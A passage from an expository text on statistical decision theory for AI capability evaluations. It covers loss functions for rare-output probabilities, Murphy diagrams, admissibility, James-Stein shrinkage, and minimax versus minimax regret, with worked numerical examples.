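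### Very small probabilities

Squared error is of little use to evaluators who want to estimate how often a system does something it should almost never do. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, an estimate of 1 in a billion has a squared error 10,000 times smaller than an estimate of 1.1% has when the true probability is 1%.

Wu and Hilton (2024) faced this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, where the true probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. They used the *Itakura-Saito loss*. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

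p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This depends only on the ratio of p to q, so a tenfold error counts the same at every scale. A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 10 − ln 10 − 1 ≈ 6.7, and a tenfold overestimate gives 0.1 + ln 10 − 1 ≈ 1.4. Log loss penalizes overestimates more. For small p, a tenfold underestimate raises the expected log loss by about 1.4p, and a tenfold overestimate raises it by about 6.7p. Because these increases are proportional to p, log loss gives much less weight to rare events.

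The Itakura-Saito loss has the same shape as LINEX with k = 1 if we measure the error in natural logarithms instead of doublings. The earlier formula then gives q = E[p], the ordinary mean, as the best report, so an unsure estimator has no reason to report above the mean even though the loss penalizes underestimates more. Squared log error penalizes a tenfold error equally in both directions, but its best report is below the mean. If the true probability is equally likely to be 1 or 100 in ten million, the mean is 50.5 in ten million, but the best report under squared log error is 10 in ten million. Wu and Hilton note that squared log error isn't a proper scoring rule.

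The main drawback of the Itakura-Saito loss is that it has no finite value when the estimate is zero, and some methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton got around this by first fitting a curve that adjusted each method's estimates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They propose the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*, which adds up a penalty over all values t between the estimate and the truth. For an underestimate, it is

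∫ (p − t)(t + e)^(−a) dt, with t running from q to p.

The penalty for an overestimate is the same, except that (t − p) replaces (p − t) and t runs from p to q. The weight (t + e)^(−a) is largest near zero, and the penalty for an underestimate covers lower values of t. A larger a therefore increases the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates.

The small number e keeps the loss finite by capping the weight at e^(−a). Without it, the weight grows without limit as t approaches zero, and the loss for an estimate of zero is infinite if a is 1 or more. The loss for an estimate of zero still depends heavily on the size of e. If a = 2 and the truth is 1 in a million, that loss is about 95 when e is 10⁻⁸ and about 9,990 when e is 10⁻¹⁰. A smaller e distorts the other losses less. In the same example, the loss for a tenfold underestimate is 5.96 with the larger e and 6.69 with the smaller,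 compared with 6.70 under the Itakura-Saito loss.

Parulekar and Liu also multiply the loss for each event by p^(a−2−γ) before averaging over many events. With γ = 0, a given relative error counts about equally however rare the event is. With a positive γ, an event ten times rarer counts 10^γ times as much. They suggest a = 1.5 and γ = 0 for neutral comparisons of methods, and a between 3 and 6 with γ between 1 and 2 for audits of catastrophic risks.

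The next table shows the weighted loss with γ = 0 and e = 0. Its last column gives the report with the lowest expected loss for the earlier estimator, which assigns equal probability to 1 and 100 in ten million.

| a | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate | Best report (in ten million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.4 | 40.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 (close to log loss) | 1.4 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
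| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 2 (Itakura-Saito) | 6.7 | 1.4 | 50.5 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.4 | 99 |

Without the weights, the best report would be the mean, 50.5, in every row. As Parulekar and Liu argue, the weights give an estimator that knows the truth no incentive to misstate a probability, since the total loss is still lowest when every estimate equals the truth. But an estimator that is unsure can lower its expected loss by reporting something other than its mean, unless a equals 2 + γ. This follows from a general theorem in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* by Gneiting (2009), which shows that weights that depend on the truth change which report minimizes the expected loss.

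### Judging a forecast without stating the loss

Gneiting's main argument is about forecasters who are asked for a single number but not told what kind. He simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician knew how the prices were generated and always reported the correct mean. An optimist reported 5 every day, and a pessimist reported 0.05.

The statistician won under squared error, with an average of 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist narrowly beat her under absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and had an average about 18 times lower than hers when the error was a percentage of the outcome. When the error was a percentage of the forecast, the optimist won. The statistician lost these three comparisons because she reported a mean, which is the best estimate under squared error but not under the other losses. A forecaster with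 the same knowledge who was told the loss in advance matched her under squared error and beat everyone under the other three.

Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast must either disclose the loss or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile. If they name a quantity, they must score the answers with a loss that is *consistent* for it, meaning that reporting that quantity minimises the expected loss. The same applies to capability estimates. If one team publishes its median for a time horizon and another publishes its mean, the second team will tend to score better on squared error in hours, even if both have the same information.

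Some quantities have no consistent loss. For example, an evaluator planning for a bad case might want to know the average time horizon over the highest 5% of the distribution. Gneiting proves that no loss for this average alone makes it the best report for every distribution. An evaluator can instead score it together with the quantile at which the top 5% begins, and *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) builds on losses that score the two together.

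### Hours, doublings and scales without units

Comparing estimators requires choosing a unit as well as the quantity to report, because the unit can change the ranking. Suppose two systems have true time horizons of 1 and 16 hours. Estimator A reports 4 and 16 hours, and estimator B reports 1 and 8. A's average absolute error is 1.5 hours and B's is 4 hours, so A is better in hours. In doublings, A's errors are 2 and 0 and B's are 0 and 1, so B is better. The ranking reverses even though the median minimizes expected absolute error in both units.

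The mean also depends on the unit. In the example with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, the mean is 5.8 hours, but averaging in doublings and converting back gives 4.3 hours. Quantiles don't depend on the unit, because changing it keeps the values in the same order. The 5/6 quantile is 16 hours either way.

Most capability scales have no natural unit, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One example is the research organisation Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses a form of item response theory. On this index, rising from 27% to 50% on a typical benchmark might count as one unit of capability and rising from 50% to 88% as two. These distances come from the S-shaped curve that the statistical model assumes, and other curves can fit the data equally well. Time horizons are measured in hours, but hours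 aren't obviously a better unit of capability. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

The essay calls its conclusion a counsel of despair. The problem is less serious for comparing estimators, because a loss function assigns a loss to each combination of estimate and truth, and these losses don't have to be proportional to a distance on any scale. The threshold rule, for example, uses only the probability that a capability is above the threshold, which stays the same however we stretch the scale. But someone who reports a squared error in index points relies on the assumed curve to decide which errors are large.

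### Comparing estimators under every suitable loss

Different losses can rank imperfect forecasts differently even when reporting the same quantity minimizes each loss in expectation. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) credits the economist Andrew Patton with showing that this can happen even with unlimited data. Patton therefore wants whoever requests a forecast to specify the exact loss. Ehm and colleagues agree that this is best when possible, but point out that a forecast may have many users, whose costs may be unknown or confidential. For such cases, they offer a way to check whether one forecaster beats another under every suitable loss.

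Their method uses the threshold decisions from before, in which someone acts whenever the reported horizon is above a threshold. The loss is zero if the report and the truth are on the same side of the threshold. Otherwise there is a loss for a false alarm or a miss. Ehm and colleagues prove that, apart from some technical exceptions, every loss that is consistent for a given quantile is a weighted sum of these threshold losses. The quantile fixes the ratio of the false-alarm loss to the miss loss, and the weights set how much each threshold matters. So if one estimator does at least as well as another at every threshold, it does at least as well under all these losses.

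Estimator A goes wrong only at thresholds between 1 and 4 hours, where it causes false alarms for the weaker system. Estimator B goes wrong only between 8 and 16 hours, where it causes misses for the stronger one, so neither is better at every threshold. Their ranking reversed with the unit because the choice of unit determines which thresholds matter most. Measuring in hours gives the range from 8 to 16 a weight of 8 and the range from 1 to 4 a weight of 3, while measuring in doublings gives them weights of 1 and 2.

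If a miss is penalized five times as heavily as a false alarm, A has the lower loss whether errors are measured in hours or doublings, but someone who only cares about a threshold of 2 hours should still prefer B. A third estimator that reports 2 and 16 hours would make errors only for thresholds between 1 and 2 hours. Under every loss that is consistent for the same quantile, it beats A if the loss gives some weight to thresholds between 2 and 4 hours and ties with A otherwise.

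There are infinitely many thresholds, but for a finite record of forecasts it's enough to check those that equal a report or a true value, because the average loss changes only there. Ehm and colleagues also plot the average loss against the threshold, which they call a Murphy diagram. If two forecasters' curves cross, the diagram shows which thresholds favour each forecaster.

Such clear-cut wins can be rare. Ehm and colleagues applied the check to artificial data on ten forecasters who gave probabilities for 21 events, and found a clear winner in only 3 of the 45 pairs. A win can also be due to chance. When Ehm and colleagues compared professional forecasters of American recessions with a simple model based on interest rates, the professionals had a lower average loss at every threshold, but the difference was statistically clear only at low thresholds.

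## Risk functions and admissibility

An estimator's risk function is its average loss at each possible level of true capability, and we can plot it as a curve. If one estimator's curve lies below another's everywhere, the choice between them is easy, but the curves usually cross.

### Eight attempts at one kind of task

Suppose a system attempts tasks of one kind eight times and succeeds X times. Each attempt succeeds with the same unknown probability t, independently of the others, so a world is simply a value of t between 0 and 1. Here are three ways to estimate t:

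- X/8, the observed success rate
- (X + 1)/10, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure
- (X + √2)/(8 + 2√2), which adds about 1.4 of each

After eight successes, these give 100%, 90% and 87%. After six, they give 75%, 70% and 68%.

Under squared error, an estimator's risk is its variance plus the square of its bias, where the bias is the difference between its average and the truth. The variance of X is 8t(1 − t). X/8 has no bias, so its risk is t(1 − t)/8. The second estimator varies less but is off by (1 − 2t)/10 on average, so its risk is

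[8t(1 − t) + (1 − 2t)²]/100.

The third has the risk

[8t(1 − t) + 2(1 − 2t)²]/(8 + 2√2)².

Since (1 − 2t)² equals 1 − 4t(1 − t), the terms with t cancel and the numerator is always 2. The risk is therefore about 0.0171 for every value of t, which makes this the minimax estimator.

| True success probability | X/8 | (X + 1)/10 | (X + √2)/(8 + 2√2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0171 |
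| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.0113 | 0.0136 | 0.0171 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.0200 | 0.0164 | 0.0171 |
| 0.5 | 0.0313 | 0.0200 | 0.0171 |

X/8 has lower risk than the constant-risk estimator when t is below about 0.163 or above about 0.837. Of the three estimators, X/8 has the lowest risk when t is below about 0.136 or above about 0.864, and the constant-risk estimator has the lowest between about 0.229 and 0.771. (X + 1)/10 is best in the two ranges between these. An evaluator who expects the system to fail or succeed almost every time would therefore choose X/8, and one who expects mixed results would choose one of the others.

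None of the three estimators dominates another, but a fourth might dominate one of them. To rule this out for (X + 1)/10, we average its risk over all values of t with equal weights. Given X successes, the mean of t under these weights is (X + 1)/10, and the mean is the only estimate that minimises expected squared error. Every other estimator therefore has a higher average risk. An estimator that dominated (X + 1)/10 would have an average risk at least as low, so none exists and (X + 1)/10 is admissible.

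The same argument works for the constant-risk estimator, with weights that are larger near t = 0.5. For X/8, the weights are 1/(t(1 − t)), which grow without limit near 0 and 1. The weighted risk of X/8 is 1/8 at every t, so its average is finite. Any estimator that doesn't report 0% after eight failures and 100% after eight successes has an infinite average. For the results in between, the weighted mean of t is X/8. So all three estimators are admissible.

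### The same estimators under log loss

Suppose the evaluator uses the estimate as a forecast for the system's next attempt and scores it with log loss. After eight failures, X/8 forecasts success with probability zero. If t is above zero, the next attempt might succeed, which would make the loss infinite. Eight failures are unlikely for most values of t (the chance is 0.4% when t is 0.5), but even a small chance of an infinite loss makes the average loss infinite. X/8 therefore has infinite risk for every t strictly between 0 and 1.

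The estimator (X + 1)/10 is always between 10% and 90%, so its loss on the next attempt is at most ln 10, about 2.3. It dominates X/8 if the state space excludes t = 0 and t = 1. At these endpoints, X/8 is always exactly right and has no loss, while (X + 1)/10 has a loss of about 0.105. So under log loss, the comparison depends on whether the evaluator thinks a system could be perfectly reliable or completely incapable. Under squared error, excluding the endpoints would change nothing, because the risk curves are continuous and an estimator with lower risk everywhere between the endpoints could not have higher risk at them.

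### Three or more quantities at once

Evaluators often estimate several capabilities together. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, studied n scores, each with an independent, normally distributed error of variance 1. The loss is the sum of the estimates' squared errors. Stein proved that reporting each score unchanged is admissible for one or two scores but inadmissible for three or more. The result holds even if the scores measure unrelated capabilities, such as chemistry, translation and chess.

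Random errors tend to push the scores away from zero. On average, the sum of the squared scores exceeds the sum of the squared true values by n. When n is large, the true values, taken together, are almost certainly closer to zero than the scores are, so it makes sense to shrink the scores toward zero.

James and Stein published a simple way to do this in 1961. If S is the sum of the squared scores, the James-Stein estimator multiplies every score by

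1 − (n − 2)/S.

The total risk of the raw scores is n. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows how the new estimator reduces it. Moving the estimates away from the scores adds the average of (n − 2)²/S to the risk, but the estimates then follow the random errors in the scores less closely, which lowers the risk by twice that amount. The total risk is therefore n minus the average of (n − 2)²/S. This is below n in every world if n is at least 3, and equal to n if n = 2.

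The formula also has a Bayesian interpretation. If the true values come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance A, the best estimate multiplies each score by 1 − 1/(A + 1). When A is unknown, the formula replaces 1/(A + 1) with an unbiased estimate, (n − 2)/S. With ten scores and A = 1, not knowing A raises the average risk by only 20%. But the James-Stein estimator has lower risk than the raw scores even if the true values don't come from such a distribution, and, as *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) points out, even if they are arbitrarily far from the value towards which the scores shrink.

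An evaluator can also shrink the scores towards their own mean instead of zero, using n − 3 in place of n − 2 and the squared distances from the mean in place of the squared scores. This requires at least four scores. The gain is larger when the true values are closer together. With ten scores that each have a standard error of 10 points, shrinking towards the mean reduces the total expected squared error by about 54% if the true values have a standard deviation of 5 points, but by only about 5% if that standard deviation is 30 points.

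Statisticians disagreed about how much this matters in practice. John Tukey said in 1972 that the savings would not exceed 10% in practical situations. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, replied with three examples in which shrinkage more than halved the squared error, though they had constructed two of them for the purpose. In the best known, they used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Shrinking the early averages towards their mean reduced the total squared error by about 71%.

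The James-Stein estimator is itself inadmissible. When S is smaller than n − 2, its shrinkage factor is negative and turns positive scores into negative estimates. *Some notes on improving upon the James-Stein estimator* explains that replacing negative factors with zero gives an estimator that dominates the original.

### One outstanding ability

Stein's result is about total error. Suppose a system takes ten tests, each with a standard error of 10 points, and scores 40 on nine of them and 80 on the tenth. The mean is 44, and the squared distances from it add up to 9 × 4² + 36² = 1,440. The shrinkage factor is 1 − 700/1,440, or about 0.514. The scores of 40 rise to about 41.9, and the score of 80 falls to 44 + 0.514 × 36, or about 62.5.

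If the true values are 40 for the nine ordinary abilities and 80 for the outstanding one, shrinkage reduces the total expected squared error over many repetitions of the ten tests from 1,000 to about 755. The error for each ordinary ability falls from 100 to about 56, but the error for the outstanding one rises from 100 to about 250. If that ability is dangerous and a developer has promised safeguards above 65 points, the raw score would trigger them but the shrunken estimate would not.

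Stein noticed this problem in his original paper. By his rough calculation, it is worst when one true value is √n standard errors from the target and all the others are exactly on it. With 100 quantities and a variance of 1, shrinkage then cuts the total expected squared error from 100 to about 50. The single outlier accounts for about 25 of that 50, compared with 1 if its raw score were used.

Efron and Morris address this by limiting how far any one estimate may move from its own score. With a limit of one standard error, the score of 80 falls only to 70, while the other nine estimates stay at 41.9. In the baseball example, a somewhat tighter limit reduced the highest possible risk for a single player from 4.60 times the risk of the raw average to 1.52 times, and kept 80% of the total savings.

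Limiting shrinkage improves the estimate if an extreme score reflects real ability, but can worsen it if the score was luck. The baseball player Clemente hit .400 in his first 45 attempts. Full shrinkage predicted about .290 for the rest of the season, a limit of one standard error would have predicted .334, and he hit .346. Munson started at .178 and then hit .316. Full shrinkage gave the best prediction for him, but his error was still the largest in the group, and the limit increased it. Clemente was already known as an exceptional hitter, so Efron and Morris had a reason to trust his high average. An evaluator who has no such information about a surprising score could test that ability on more tasks, since four times as many would halve the standard error.

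As another precaution, Stein suggested dividing a large set of quantities into groups and shrinking the estimates within each group separately. An evaluator might put several hacking tests in one group and translation tests in another. Every method that combines results, including a time-horizon fit that assumes the same slope for all systems, requires a similar choice about which results belong together.

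### When Stein's effect disappears

Stein's effect also occurs with distributions other than the normal. Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, credits the statistician Lawrence Brown with showing that it is a general phenomenon in three or more dimensions. But the effect depends on the possible test results and on the loss.

Gutmann (1982), in *Stein's Paradox is Impossible in Problems with Finite Sample Space*, proved that the paradox cannot occur when each test has only finitely many possible results, as success counts do. If an evaluator gives a system eight attempts at each of ten kinds of task, reporting X/8 for each kind, where X is the number of successes, is admissible under total squared error. If the system always succeeds at one kind of task and always fails at the other nine, X/8 is exactly right for all ten, and shrinking the estimates towards their mean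 would introduce errors.

In practice, this theorem is a weak argument against shrinkage. Batting averages are also calculated from success counts, and shrinking them worked very well. With counts, an evaluator has no guarantee that shrinkage helps in every world, but it may still help in every world the evaluator considers likely.

Whether shrinking improves on the raw scores also depends on the loss. Stein warned that little or no improvement might be possible if the loss is the largest single error instead of the sum of squared errors. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid one badly wrong estimate therefore has less reason to shrink. *Examples of Berger's Phenomenon in the Estimation of Independent Normal Means* (1980) considers squared errors whose weights depend on the true values. The raw scores are inadmissible for as few as two quantities if the weights grow exponentially with the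 true value, but they are admissible for any number of quantities with certain other weights.

Basu, Nguyen and Sun (2020), in *Admissibility of solution estimators for stochastic optimization*, found that the effect can also vanish when people use estimates to make a choice. Stochastic optimisation is the search for the decision with the lowest expected cost when costs are uncertain. The usual method is to choose the decision that would have cost least on average in the observed data, and the loss is how much its expected cost exceeds that of the best decision. They proved that this method is admissible for any number of uncertain quantities if the errors in those quantities are normal, the cost is a weighted sum of those quantities, and the set of possible decisions is closed and bounded.

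For example, suppose an evaluator has tried ten elicitation methods on a few tasks and must choose one for the full test. The loss is how far the chosen method's true average falls below the best method's. Under the same assumptions about the errors, picking the method with the highest observed average is admissible. Shrinking the ten averages towards their mean by the same positive factor wouldn't change the choice, because it keeps them in the same order. The order can change only if the averages have different standard errors, since the less certain ones then shrink more.

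Basu and colleagues also studied a quadratic cost like the one in Stein's problem, but with fixed limits on each number the decision maker can choose. The usual method is then admissible for up to four numbers. They suspect this is true however many numbers there are, but have proved it only for decisions within a ball.

### Admissible procedures and priors

The argument that (X + 1)/10 is admissible works for any estimator that uniquely minimises Bayes risk for some prior. If several estimators tie for the lowest Bayes risk, some of them may be inadmissible. For example, if an evaluator is certain that t is either 0 or 1, every estimator that reports 0% after eight failures and 100% after eight successes has zero Bayes risk. This includes an estimator that absurdly reports 100% after one success and 0% after seven.

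*Complete class theorems* go in the other direction, from admissible procedures to priors. If there are finitely many worlds, and a technical condition guarantees a best procedure for every prior, then every admissible procedure minimises Bayes risk for some prior. With two worlds, we can plot each procedure as a point whose coordinates are its risks in the two worlds. Choosing between procedures at random gives the points on the lines between them, so the points form a convex shape. The admissible procedures lie on its lower left edge. At each of them, a straight line touches the shape without cutting through it, and the slope of this line gives the prior probabilities of the two worlds.

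In the earlier table with three worlds and five reports, the 8-hour report was admissible but was not the best report in any world. It minimises expected loss only if the probability of the 16-hour world is exactly 1/6, and even then it ties with the reports of 4 and 16 hours. So an admissible report can be optimal only under a specific prior that few people would hold.

With infinitely many worlds, an admissible estimator may not be a Bayes estimator for any single prior. Robert and Rousseau state the more general result that every admissible estimator is a limit of Bayes estimators. For example, X/8 is the limit of (X + c)/(8 + 2c) as c approaches zero, and each of these estimators minimises Bayes risk for some prior. But a limit of Bayes estimators can be inadmissible. As the prior variance A grows, the Bayes estimates in Stein's problem approach the raw scores, which are inadmissible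 for three or more quantities.

Hsuan (1979), in *A Stepwise Bayesian Procedure*, describes the admissible estimators more exactly for finitely many worlds and strictly convex losses, which include squared error. His procedure applies several priors in turn, each determining reports that the earlier ones did not, and it can produce every admissible estimator. The same idea yields X/8. A prior on t = 0 and t = 1 determines the reports after eight failures or eight successes, and a second prior on the values in between determines the other seven.

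*The Bayesian Way* (2025) takes such results as strong theoretical support for Bayesian methods. They show, roughly, that evaluators who want to avoid dominated estimators will act as if they had a prior, but they don't show that this prior is reasonable.

### What admissibility fails to exclude

An evaluator who ignores the test and always answers "4 hours" has zero risk when the true time horizon is 4 hours. Another estimator can match this only if it also gives 4 hours for every result that could occur at that horizon. If every possible result could occur there, however improbably, the other estimator must be identical, so always answering "4 hours" is admissible. A Bayesian who was certain from the start that the horizon was 4 hours would give the same answer.

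Some estimators that do use the data are hardly better. Skibinsky and Rukhin, in *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map*, cite a 1971 theorem that describes all admissible estimators of a success probability under squared error. Each reports 0% up to some number of successes, 100% from some higher number upwards, and something like a Bayes estimate in between. Any of these three parts may be missing. With eight attempts, an estimator that reports 0% after seven or fewer successes and 100% after eight is admissible, even though almost every evaluator would prefer X/8 after seven successes. It is admissible because 0% is an excellent estimate when t is extremely close to zero, and any rival that reports more than 0% after seven or fewer successes will do slightly worse for such t.

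An estimator can also be inadmissible without being bad. Raw scores are inadmissible in Stein's problem, but their total risk is never above n. Always answering "4 hours" is admissible, but its risk has no upper limit if the true horizon can be arbitrarily long. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Coulson and Wells, 2026) gives a less extreme example. It estimates several normal means using the prior implied by a common type of Bayesian neural network. The estimator minimises Bayes risk for that prior and is therefore admissible, but for some true means its risk is higher than that of the raw scores. The prior gives too little probability to large true values, so the estimator shrinks large scores too much. When Coulson and Wells made the scale of the prior uncertain in a suitable way, the new estimator was admissible and, for five or more means, never had a higher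 risk than the raw scores.

An evaluator who learns that an estimator is inadmissible should find out how much lower the better estimator's risk is, and in which states of the world. For example, Stein suggested shrinking groups of scores separately. He thought the resulting estimator was probably inadmissible, but that this was unlikely to matter in practice.

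## Minimax and minimax regret

There are infinitely many estimators, so nobody can find the one with the lowest worst-case risk by comparing them one at a time. Statisticians usually use a prior to find this minimax estimator, even though the criterion doesn't include one.

### How to find a minimax estimator

For any prior, an estimator's average risk can't exceed its highest risk. So no estimator's highest risk can be below the lowest average risk achievable under that prior. Suppose an AI model attempts one kind of task eight times, and the prior gives equal weight to every success probability t. The estimator with the lowest average squared error is then (X + 1)/10, where X is the number of successes, and its average squared error is about 0.0167. So every estimator of t has a risk of at least 0.0167 for some t.

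Different priors give different floors, and a prior that gives the highest possible floor is called *least favourable*. *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) shows how to recognise one. If an estimator minimises average risk under some prior, and its highest risk is no higher than its average risk under that prior, then the estimator is minimax and the prior is least favourable. An estimator with the same risk in every world always meets the second condition.

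To apply this to n attempts, consider the estimators (X + a)/(n + 2a), which add a imaginary successes and a imaginary failures. For every positive a, this is the best estimator under some prior. Its risk is

[a² + (n − 4a²) t(1 − t)]/(n + 2a)².

The term with t disappears when a = √n/2. With eight attempts, a is √2, which gives the constant-risk estimator (X + √2)/(8 + 2√2). Its risk of 0.0171 is only slightly above the floor of 0.0167 from the equal-weights prior.

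The least favourable prior here gives more weight to values of t near 0.5, where results vary most. It can't put all its weight on 0.5, because the evaluator could then report 50% and always be right. The prior also isn't unique. Hoff points out that the estimator depends only on the prior's first n + 1 moments, and with eight attempts, a prior on just five well-chosen values of t would lead to the same estimator. Nobody needs to believe such a prior, since it is used only to prove that the estimator is minimax.

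The same formula works if a grader scores each attempt between 0 and 1 instead of pass or fail, with the total score replacing X. Hoff shows that the worst case is still a grader who gives only zeros and ones, because such scores vary the most.

The minimax estimator becomes less attractive as the number of attempts grows. With eight attempts, its risk at t = 0.5 is 45% lower than that of the observed success rate. With 100 attempts, its risk is only 17% lower at t = 0.5 and is more than four times as high at t = 0.05.

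Which estimator is minimax also depends on the loss. If the loss is the squared error divided by t(1 − t), an error of one percentage point counts about 25 times as much when the true success rate is 1% as when it is 50%. X/8 is minimax under this loss because its risk is 1/8 for every t strictly between 0 and 1 and it minimises the average risk under the equal-weights prior. The risk of the earlier minimax estimator now grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1, because its mean squared error stays at 0.0171 while the divisor shrinks to zero.

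### Differences and ties

Subtracting two systems' minimax estimates doesn't give the minimax estimate of the difference between them. Suppose each system makes eight attempts, with X successes for the first and Y for the second. Hoff derives the minimax estimate of the difference between their success probabilities, which in this case is (Y − X)/10. If the first system succeeds three times and the second seven, the estimate is 40 percentage points. The observed rates differ by 50 points, and the two separate minimax estimates differ by 37.

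| Estimate of the difference | Highest risk |
|---|---|
| (Y − X)/10 | 0.040 |
| Difference between the observed rates | 0.063 |
| Difference between the two minimax estimates | 0.068 |

The estimator in the last row does worst when one system always fails and the other always succeeds. Each system's estimate is then 13 points too close to 50%, and the two errors add up.

Several estimators can tie under minimax. With three or more normally distributed scores, the raw scores and the James-Stein estimator are both minimax, although the James-Stein estimator has lower risk in every world. Its advantage shrinks towards zero as the true values move away from the target towards which it shrinks the scores, so the two estimators have the same highest risk. If the noise in the scores could be arbitrarily large, every estimator has infinite highest risk, so all of them are minimax. Hoff suggests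 either assuming an upper limit on the noise or dividing the squared error by the noise's variance.

### Minimax in the three-world table

The earlier table has worlds with true time horizons of 2, 4 and 16 hours. The loss per doubling is 5 for underestimates and 1 for overestimates. The highest losses for reports of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours are 20, 15, 10, 5 and 3, so minimax selects 16 hours.

If the evaluator may report any number, about 11.3 hours is better. That report is 2.5 doublings above 2 hours and half a doubling below 16 hours, so the loss is 2.5 in both of those worlds. A higher report would increase the loss in the 2-hour world, and a lower one would increase it in the 16-hour world.

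An evaluator who can only choose from the five reports could toss a coin to choose between 8 and 16 hours. The expected loss is again 2.5 in both the 2-hour and 16-hour worlds. Manski notes that randomizing can similarly improve decisions under minimax regret. Randomizing only helps someone who judges the procedure before the coin lands, since the report will still be 8 or 16 hours.

The least favourable prior gives the 2-hour world a probability of 5/6 and the 16-hour world a probability of 1/6. Every report between 2 and 16 hours then has an expected loss of 2.5. The world in which the score is accurate has probability zero, and removing it from the table wouldn't change the minimax report.

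### When every option is costly

Regret is the excess of a report's loss over the lowest achievable loss. In the three-world table, a correct report has zero loss, so regret equals loss and minimax regret also gives 11.3 hours. The two criteria agree whenever a correct report has zero loss, as under squared error or pinball loss.

Minimax and minimax regret can disagree when some worlds bring large losses whatever anyone does. Suppose a developer must decide what to do with a system that may be dangerous, and the losses are as follows.

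| Decision | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Release with safeguards | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Withhold | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The highest losses are 100, 40 and 30, so a developer who follows minimax withholds the system. The highest regrets are 70, 10 and 30, so one who follows minimax regret releases it with safeguards. In the dangerous world, every option loses at least 30. Compared with releasing with safeguards, withholding reduces the loss by 10 in that world but increases it by 20 if the system is safe.

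A developer who minimised expected loss would choose safeguards if the probability of danger was between 1/7 and 2/3, and would withhold only if it was higher. So in this example minimax leads to the same decision as a fairly strong belief that the system is dangerous.

### Savage's case for regret

Savage's main objection to minimax was that, in some cases, no amount of relevant evidence would change what it recommends. Manski recounts that Savage thought this absurd.

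The release decision is such a case. Suppose a test for whether the system is dangerous is wrong only once in 1,000 times in either world. The developer could release the system if the test finds it safe and withhold it otherwise. This rule has an expected loss of 0.03 in the safe world and 0.999 × 30 + 0.001 × 100 = 30.07 in the dangerous one. Always withholding has a loss of 30 in both. Because 30.07 is more than 30, minimax favours ignoring the test, even though using it would save almost 30 in the safe world. The same is true of any test that is ever wrong. Minimax regret favours using the test, because the rule's highest regret is 0.07 and that of always withholding is 30.

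Manski gives a practical reason for preferring minimax regret to minimax. When someone chooses between two medical treatments after a randomised trial, minimax regret usually leads to roughly the common-sense rule of picking the treatment with the better average result, while minimax commonly leads to a rule that ignores the trial results. This can happen, for example, when it is possible that both treatments always fail. Every rule then has the same worst case, so using the trial results can't improve it.

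Minimax regret also has an advantage over significance tests, which many researchers would use to choose between two treatments. A standard test switches to the new treatment only if the evidence for it is strong enough. With 145 patients per treatment and no prior knowledge of the success rates, Manski and Tetenov found that this test has a maximum regret of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for picking the treatment with the better average. The test makes wrongly switching to the new treatment less likely, but it often keeps an old treatment that is clearly worse. An evaluator who chooses between two elicitation methods after equal numbers of trials faces the same problem.

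But using regret doesn't guarantee that evidence will affect the estimate. According to *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015), Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw as minimax. The three-world table, where loss and regret are equal, gives a mild example. Suppose a new check reveals with certainty whether the score is accurate, but can't tell an inflated score from poor elicitation. If the score is accurate, the true horizon is 4 hours, and still reporting 11.3 hours gives a regret of 1.5. This is below the unavoidable 2.5 in the other worlds, so ignoring the check still satisfies minimax regret. Only admissibility rules it out, because reporting 4 hours whenever the check confirms the score is better in that world and no worse in the others.

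### The irrelevant option

The best-known objection to minimax regret, made by the statistician Herman Chernoff in 1954, is that adding an undesirable option can change the choice among the others.

Suppose the developer could also destroy the system, with a loss of 100 if it is safe and 5 if it is dangerous. The lowest achievable loss in the dangerous world falls from 30 to 5, so every other option's regret in that world rises by 25. The highest regret is now 35 for safeguards, 30 for withholding and 100 for destroying the system. Adding an option that the developer doesn't choose has therefore changed its choice from safeguards to withholding.

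This can also happen when comparing capability estimators. Suppose an evaluator defines an estimator's regret at each t as its risk minus the lowest risk of any estimator on a list. For eight attempts and squared error, adding to the list an estimator that always reports 50% has the following effect.

| Estimator | Highest regret, first three only | Highest regret, all four |
|---|---|---|
| X/8 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
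| (X + 1)/10 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| (X + √2)/(8 + 2√2) | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Always 50% | (not on the list) | 0.250 |

Adding a useless estimator to the comparison changes the minimax regret choice from (X + 1)/10 to the constant-risk estimator. The evaluator can prevent this by measuring regret against a correct report, which is closer to Savage's definition. But a correct report has zero loss, so regret equals loss and minimax regret becomes ordinary minimax.

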